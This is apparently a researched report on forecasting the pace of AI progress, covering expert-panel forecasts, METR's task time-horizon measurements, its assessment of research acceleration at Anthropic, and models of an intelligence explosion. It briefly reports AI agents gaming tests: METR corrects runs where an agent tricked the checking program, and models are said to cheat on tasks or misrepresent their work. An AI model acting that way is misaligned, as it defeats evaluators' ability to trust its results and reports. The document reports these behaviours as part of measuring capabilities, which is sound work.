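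Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers gave very similar answers. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups (7.8%) showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 5%. An expert's profession is therefore a poor predictor of their side in the dispute over pace. Company leaders publicly predicted much faster progress than the median expert did, although Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that those statements don't match the LEAP questions closely enough for a direct comparison.

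Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts in the first waves, but not on every question in later waves. The table gives median forecasts from three later waves. ForecastBench is a test that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
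| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Capacity of very large data centres in 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to reading the ForecastBench dates as a sign that superforecasters expect AI to overtake them soon. Many of those who gave an early date wrote that AI beating superforecasters on the benchmark would mean little. The superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024, many questions favour systems with quick access to data, and developers can enter new systems every two weeks until one gets lucky. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the matter, but the written explanations support its point that an early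 date can come from doubts about the test.

### What the written explanations reveal

The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI research and the companies doing it. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

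Experts also forecast that the leading AI companies' value per employee would rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by 2030. Some panellists attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without many new staff. Two people can therefore forecast similar valuations while disagreeing about whether AI is useful.

Panellists had disagreed from the start about what to conclude from recent AI progress. One expert thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's launch gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another called three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought that highly autonomous systems could follow. They had seen the same releases but disagreed about how large a change those releases represented.

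The explanations about mathematics are the most relevant to the dispute over missing abilities. In the second wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous problems had been solved when the experts answered. A quarter of the experts gave a chance of 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

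Most of those with high forecasts thought that better versions of current models would be enough, especially with proof-checking software and human help. Those with low forecasts often thought that the problems needed new concepts, and that models trained on existing patterns could not produce them without a different architecture. This is the sceptics' second premise, that more scale will not supply the missing abilities, applied to a particular test. (OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.)

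Some of the apparent disagreement was about the terms of the question. Panellists with low forecasts often counted AI's help only if it was indispensable, while those with high forecasts counted any meaningful speed-up. Others noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which made an award by 2027 nearly impossible however good the mathematics was. In a single survey that collected only numbers, all of this would have looked like disagreement about AI.

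Other doubts were about the economy. One expert compared it to shipping, where a bottleneck in the Suez Canal causes more disruption as traffic grows. If AI speeds up most work, the steps it can't do will hold back the rest. This is a reason to expect slow economic effects, but not necessarily slow improvement in the models.

Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth and employment came more from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy than from different views of how soon it would arrive.

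### Forecasts that take the pace as given

Two later waves assumed the slow and rapid scenarios and did not produce a new forecast of which was more likely. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

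The tenth wave, in June and July, was about the benefits of AI. The median expert forecast that American life expectancy in 2100 would be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. Rapid progress would also raise annual growth in advanced economies to 5% in 2050, from a recent average of about 2%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

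So the panel thinks that the pace of progress up to 2030 would make a large difference, both good and bad, to the rest of the century. But these gaps don't isolate the effect of faster AI progress, because a panellist who imagines rapid progress may also imagine weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, and either could raise the risk by itself.

### When the panel is its own judge

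Outside sources will provide the answers to many LEAP questions. For example, Epoch AI, a research group, will report scores on a mathematics benchmark, and official statistics will give the number of jobs. The answers to the scenario and AGI questions depend on what the panellists themselves later say.

The 2050 forecast therefore depends on when panellists would recognise AGI, as well as on when AI becomes capable enough. Nobody is likely to test a system in every office occupation, so panellists would have to judge from partial evidence. Depending on how cautious they are, they might agree that AGI exists too soon or years too late. The panel's membership will also change completely if it lasts until 2050, and the institute has so far planned only three years of survey waves.

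The 2030 vote is closer but has a similar weakness. In 2025, panellists disagreed about whether AI had already reached the slow scenario. Unless they interpret the descriptions more similarly by 2030, the vote will partly measure how strictly each person reads a few pages of text. Paying people for accuracy doesn't help, because it rewards them for predicting the vote even if the vote is wrong.

Questions whose answers can be checked against outside results avoid these problems but cover less. A programming score is weak evidence of ability in law or medicine, and the questions closest to the general pace of AI take the most judgement to settle. Murphy and colleagues hope to learn about that general pace by finding out who forecasts best over months or a few years, then looking at what those people expect in the long run. This will help only if skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores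 carries over to predicting AGI, and the panel has not run long enough for anyone to know whether it does.

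## Measured trends in task length and research speed

Surveys and panels collect opinions about the pace of AI progress, while METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tries to measure it by tracking the length of tasks AI can complete. Several forecasts of very fast progress start from METR's graph of those lengths.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

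1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.
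3. An AI agent attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the checking program, and correct those scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon works the same way.

The curve is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which amounts to this formula:

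P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here *t* is the task's length, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. These estimates give a *b* of about 0.6. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the horizon about tenfold. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but it is unreliable that far from the 50% point. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

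A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success varies between tasks of that length rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

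### Doubling times and recent horizons

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and recalculated how long the 50% horizon takes to double:

| Models included | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and a doubling every 131 days multiplies it by about 7. Changing the tasks shortened the estimated recent doubling time by five weeks, a sign of how uncertain the estimate is. The error range on the older tasks, 129 to 211 days, already included the newer figure.

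*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts growth since 2024 at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers will no longer be able to expand reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for correct answers) as quickly. While reinforcement learning took only a small share of their computing budgets, they could expand it much faster than those budgets grew. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the budgets do.

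In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The longest 80% horizon reached 3 hours and 6 minutes that month. By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that even for Opus 4.6, the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that the human times for many of the longest tasks are guesses.

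In November, METR responded with a set of much longer and more open-ended tasks, introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

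### How firm the trend is

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculations with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

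A doubling may also represent different amounts of improvement at different points on the graph. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. This means some of the early doublings took less improvement than later ones, even though the doubling time stayed the same.

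### Extending the trend to a month of work

If the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, it would have to double about 5.75 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long.

| Time per doubling | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 23 | April 2028 |
| Seven months | 40 | September 2029 |
| Four months at first, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 18 | November 2027 |

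In the last row, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. The doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40 months. After 39 months, the horizon would have doubled 35 times and reached about 12 million years. By September 2029, the horizon would be one working month if each doubling takes seven months, about 19 working months if each takes four, and infinite if the doublings start at four months and keep shrinking. But the first month-long task would come only five months sooner with shrinking doublings than with constant four-month ones.

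An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than 3.1 hours, the date would be about five months later at the faster constant rate and eight months later at the slower one. The main uncertainty is whether the doubling time will stay constant, shrink or grow, which seven years of past measurements can't show.

A 167-hour horizon would also fall well short of a month of an employee's work. METR compares its timings to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, so an experienced employee would do the same tasks faster. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it.

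### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can watch agents doing real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's research staff used coding agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task in their sessions would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

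These figures measure something different from METR's. No one timed a human on the tasks, and a success could include human help, which METR's agents don't get. But the tasks were ones that researchers wanted done, and they included the complications that METR's tasks leave out. OpenAI considered the agents an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

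In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used later OpenAI data and figures from Google to argue that the extrapolations are badly wrong. Naam converted models' scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons. For the same models, the converted 80% horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models as of 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

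The 26.7-hour figure comes from a conversion, not a METR measurement. METR's highest published 80% time horizon in May was 3.1 hours, which would have had to double about every five weeks to reach 26.7 hours by September. Part of Naam's gap may therefore come from the conversion. But even 3.1 hours is about 15 times as long as 12 minutes, so a large gap remains without the conversion.

Naam answers several objections from readers. One is that the capability index may be the wrong measure. Another is that Anthropic may be so far ahead that data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best systems can do. Naam replies that Anthropic has not published comparable data, and urges it to do so.

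Readers also suggested that some of the tasks were impossible. A modest share of impossible tasks could produce much of the gap at the 80% level. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the feasible tasks to succeed 80% of the time overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6, that requirement would shorten the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 7. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

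The trend is harder to explain away in the same way. Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Researchers may have delegated harder work as the agents improved, which would have held success rates down, and OpenAI did see researchers delegate more high-level tasks over the year. Still, four months of slow growth in the horizon on real work is evidence that METR's doubling time doesn't measure how quickly AI becomes more useful to a research team.

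### What a capability index measures

Individual benchmarks become useless for tracking progress once models score close to 100%. Epoch AI avoids this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score with no fixed maximum. If the score rises twice as fast as before, one might conclude that AI is improving twice as fast.

That conclusion follows only if every point on the scale stands for the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. If points at the top of the scale are easier to gain than points lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration. The objection also applies to time horizons, as Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes illustrates.

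An index is also limited by its benchmarks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning. Progress may not have accelerated on work that is harder to check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another test, in which models had no outside tools, though it had little early data for comparison.

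### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of the pace of progress at one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

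The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it leaves out the choice of models and the assumed spread of task difficulty. Different analysis choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's complaint about the scale therefore matters in practice here, because a different scale could make most of the acceleration disappear.

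After also considering other evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but said that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the compute used for training was not the cause. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

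Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. The redacted evidence was not conclusive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

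Whether the figure is just above or just below two matters because Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the company's private estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

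### A steeper trend or a late catch-up

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) responded to the assessment with another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes. The industry's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same factor. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

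A catch-up by Anthropic would also explain the 1.4 figure. If other companies had already sped up in 2024, the earlier industry rate that METR uses for comparison already included some of that faster growth. METR accepts that Anthropic's slow past growth could have inflated its estimate. Anthropic's new rate should level off if the company was catching up, but keep rising if the cause is growing help from AI, so the next year of scores should help to distinguish the two explanations.

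A single big release could also look like a faster trend. Claude Mythos Preview was much stronger than the models before it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could fit one jump with no lasting change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph, allowing for both a jump and a change of slope, and got a rate 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. These versions still show some acceleration, but less than the headline figure.

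### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If each contributes half of normal progress and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, the speedup in labour must be the square of the speedup in methods, so Cotra's range of two to three times for methods becomes four to nine times for labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to around ten times.

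Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, reporting that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. METR gave these answers little weight because people had voted with emoji and had not thought for long.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in compute for training but not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers can suddenly test far more ideas has good reason to give them more chips. Interviews at Anthropic and data from OpenAI are consistent with this argument. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now try many more. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments as they used agents more, but the company notes that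 its available compute had grown a lot too.

In a fuller version of the argument, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI tripled the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers, that alone would multiply software progress by 3^0.55, or about 1.8. If the company also tripled its experimental compute, progress would be multiplied by a further 3^0.45, or about 1.6, and so would triple overall. Labour would then get 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI would reduce AI's share to 44%.

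The calculation assumes that Anthropic could buy three times the compute without paying more per chip or taking chips away from customers. If it could not, compute grew less and AI contributed more than the calculation implies. Public spending data don't settle this. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's total compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But that total includes training and serving customers, while Tadepalli's argument requires experimental compute to have grown faster than its own past trend.

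METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then it would have had neither the chips nor the faster researchers without AI, so both can be attributed to AI. A regulator who wants to predict the effect of capping experimental compute needs Tadepalli's split.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up researchers as much as they say. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as help worth as much as every employee doing four hours of work per hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Tadepalli calculates that with a sevenfold speed-up in this sense, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would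 give up in such a trade, the median answer was 30%, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

That comparison is less damaging than it looks. OpenAI's researchers were choosing between the newest models and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the 1.3 figure excludes any speed-up they already got from GPT-5.2. They also work at a different company. Tadepalli himself expects the true speed-up to be higher. But the answers suggest that people give much lower figures when they have to say what they would give up.

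*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's later attempt to measure the effect with an experiment. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes a difference in skill between the groups an unlikely explanation. But this was a pilot with one well-defined task, and it compared a new model with an older one, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

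Settling the dispute over experimental compute requires figures from the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI and how they allocate their compute. If the compute figures separate experiments from training and go back to before late 2025, outsiders could check whether experimental compute grew as Tadepalli expects.

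## Arguments for explosive, steady and slow progress

When a company uses AI to improve its own models, each improvement gives it a better research assistant, so the next one may come sooner. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called the runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion. Much of the disagreement about the pace of AI progress is over whether the loop will speed up, hold steady or slow down.

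The most detailed recent argument that AI progress could speed up is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper has 22 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while new chips take years to design and manufacture. Forethought, a research group, had argued in 2025 that better software alone could make AI dramatically more capable on existing chips.

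The argument for an explosion that reaches every field has four premises:

1. AI can do most or all of the work of AI research.
2. The AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.
3. A shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't hold it back.
4. AI that excels at AI research soon excels at other work too.

### AI as a research workforce

AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Coding is easier to hand over to AI than the rest of research, so the company's figures for research and development as a whole matter more. In March 2026, AI did 1% of this work while people supervised it only at a high level, and by August it did 26%.

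Chan and colleagues also note that models sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in its report on a July 2025 expert workshop that some observers saw AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. That view is harder to defend now that AI completes a quarter of one company's research work largely by itself.

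People at the leading AI companies expect AI research to be fully automated soon. According to Lermen (2026), Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and Pachocki predicted a fully automated research system by 2028. Both have seen unpublished results, but they also work for companies that benefit when investors believe such forecasts.

If AI did reach expert level, it could supply far more researchers than the thousands of people the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per day. On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction.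 This assumes that an expert-level model would cost about as much to run as today's models, and so many researchers would often duplicate each other's work.

### When research outruns the difficulty of new ideas

In computer chips, farming and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers, because the easy ideas went first. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation to find out whether automated research could overcome this:

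dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ sets how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

With full automation, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the equation makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, which gives the condition for a self-sustaining speed-up:

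r = λ / β > 1

Roughly speaking, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when research labour doubles. Progress continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1 and slows down if it is lower.

Chan and colleagues take their values from work by Ho and Whitfill, who estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

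For a case on the other side, suppose that *r* is 0.73, the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's 90% range for one of the areas, and that β is still 1.01. Each doubling then takes 21% longer than the last:

| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 6th | 1.2 | 11.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 20.8 |
| All nine | 17 | 98 |

In the fast case, after 17 months software is improving more than ten times as fast as it is today. In the slow case, the improvement made in those 17 months takes over eight years, and by the end software is improving at less than a fifth of its original rate.

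The evidence can't rule out either case. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three areas the 90% range extends below 1. They measured research labour by counting people who had published in each area, a crude proxy. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

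The value of λ is also surprisingly high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. Economists who use this equation usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. With λ = 1 and β = 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and progress would be almost perfectly steady. (This is only an illustration, since fitting the data with a lower λ would change β too.)

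### Chips and time for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much labour with the same chips would make software progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates from the same model that doubling experimental compute relative to its usual trend would speed up overall progress by 24%, with no extra help from AI.

This limit is more serious the larger experiments must be. If they must grow in proportion to the biggest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so. Chan and colleagues call the evidence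 mixed and ask companies for more data.

Time is another limit. The equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one, but a long training run now takes three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go around the loop once. When *r* is above 1, the smooth equation predicts infinite capability in a finite time. Ord proves that, however much each step adds, this can't happen in a loop made of separate steps unless the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero.

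Ord's result doesn't rule out very fast progress. If each generation doubles capability and takes at least a month, capability can grow up to about 4,000-fold a year without ever becoming infinite. Ord thinks a plausible path starts with growth at human speed, which accelerates as AI shortens the generation time and then settles at a high but constant percentage rate. Capability finally levels off as it approaches a ceiling, which could be set by the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data. An explosion could therefore end well short of the best possible intelligence.

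Companies may also be able to avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way.

Tasks that AI can't do would slow the loop as well. If humans still did a tenth of the research work at its present speed, research would speed up only tenfold even if AI did the rest instantly. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. They add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

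### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses these arguments to forecast dates. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to an intelligence explosion in 2027. The scenario was faster than its authors' central forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the explosion was already 2028 when the scenario was published, and other authors had later dates.

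The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which came out that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The forecasts use these milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** The leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
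- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model tracks effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it. Forecasters first estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In the original version, they did this by extending METR's time horizons to the length of task they thought such a system must handle.

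Faster coding lets researchers try more ideas, but someone still has to choose which experiments are worth running. In the model, this skill is called research taste and is assumed to improve as effective compute grows. Once AI has good enough taste and coding skill, a company no longer needs human researchers, and SAR has arrived. AI researchers then improve the software, which raises effective compute, which produces better AI researchers. TED-AI comes later in the same process. The model therefore includes the fourth premise, that skill at AI research carries over to other work.

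### The forecasts of April, August and November 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results from three recent models. Both shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer.

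By August, the group was less happy with this method, since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two more, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates. Assuming that companies went as fast as they technically could, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

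They preferred the method based on programmers' speed. Its simplest version assumes that the speed-up factor minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that this quantity was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up factor of 20. The quantity therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

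The date depends heavily on the starting speed-up. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times. METR had measured 1.04 to 1.2 times in its own study, but thought those figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 4 would bring the date forward to September 2027, while starting from 1.04 would push it back to spring 2030.

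The August model also accounted for the fact that a company must train a new model before it benefits from better software. This is close to Ord's point about generation time, and including it made the fastest explosions less likely.

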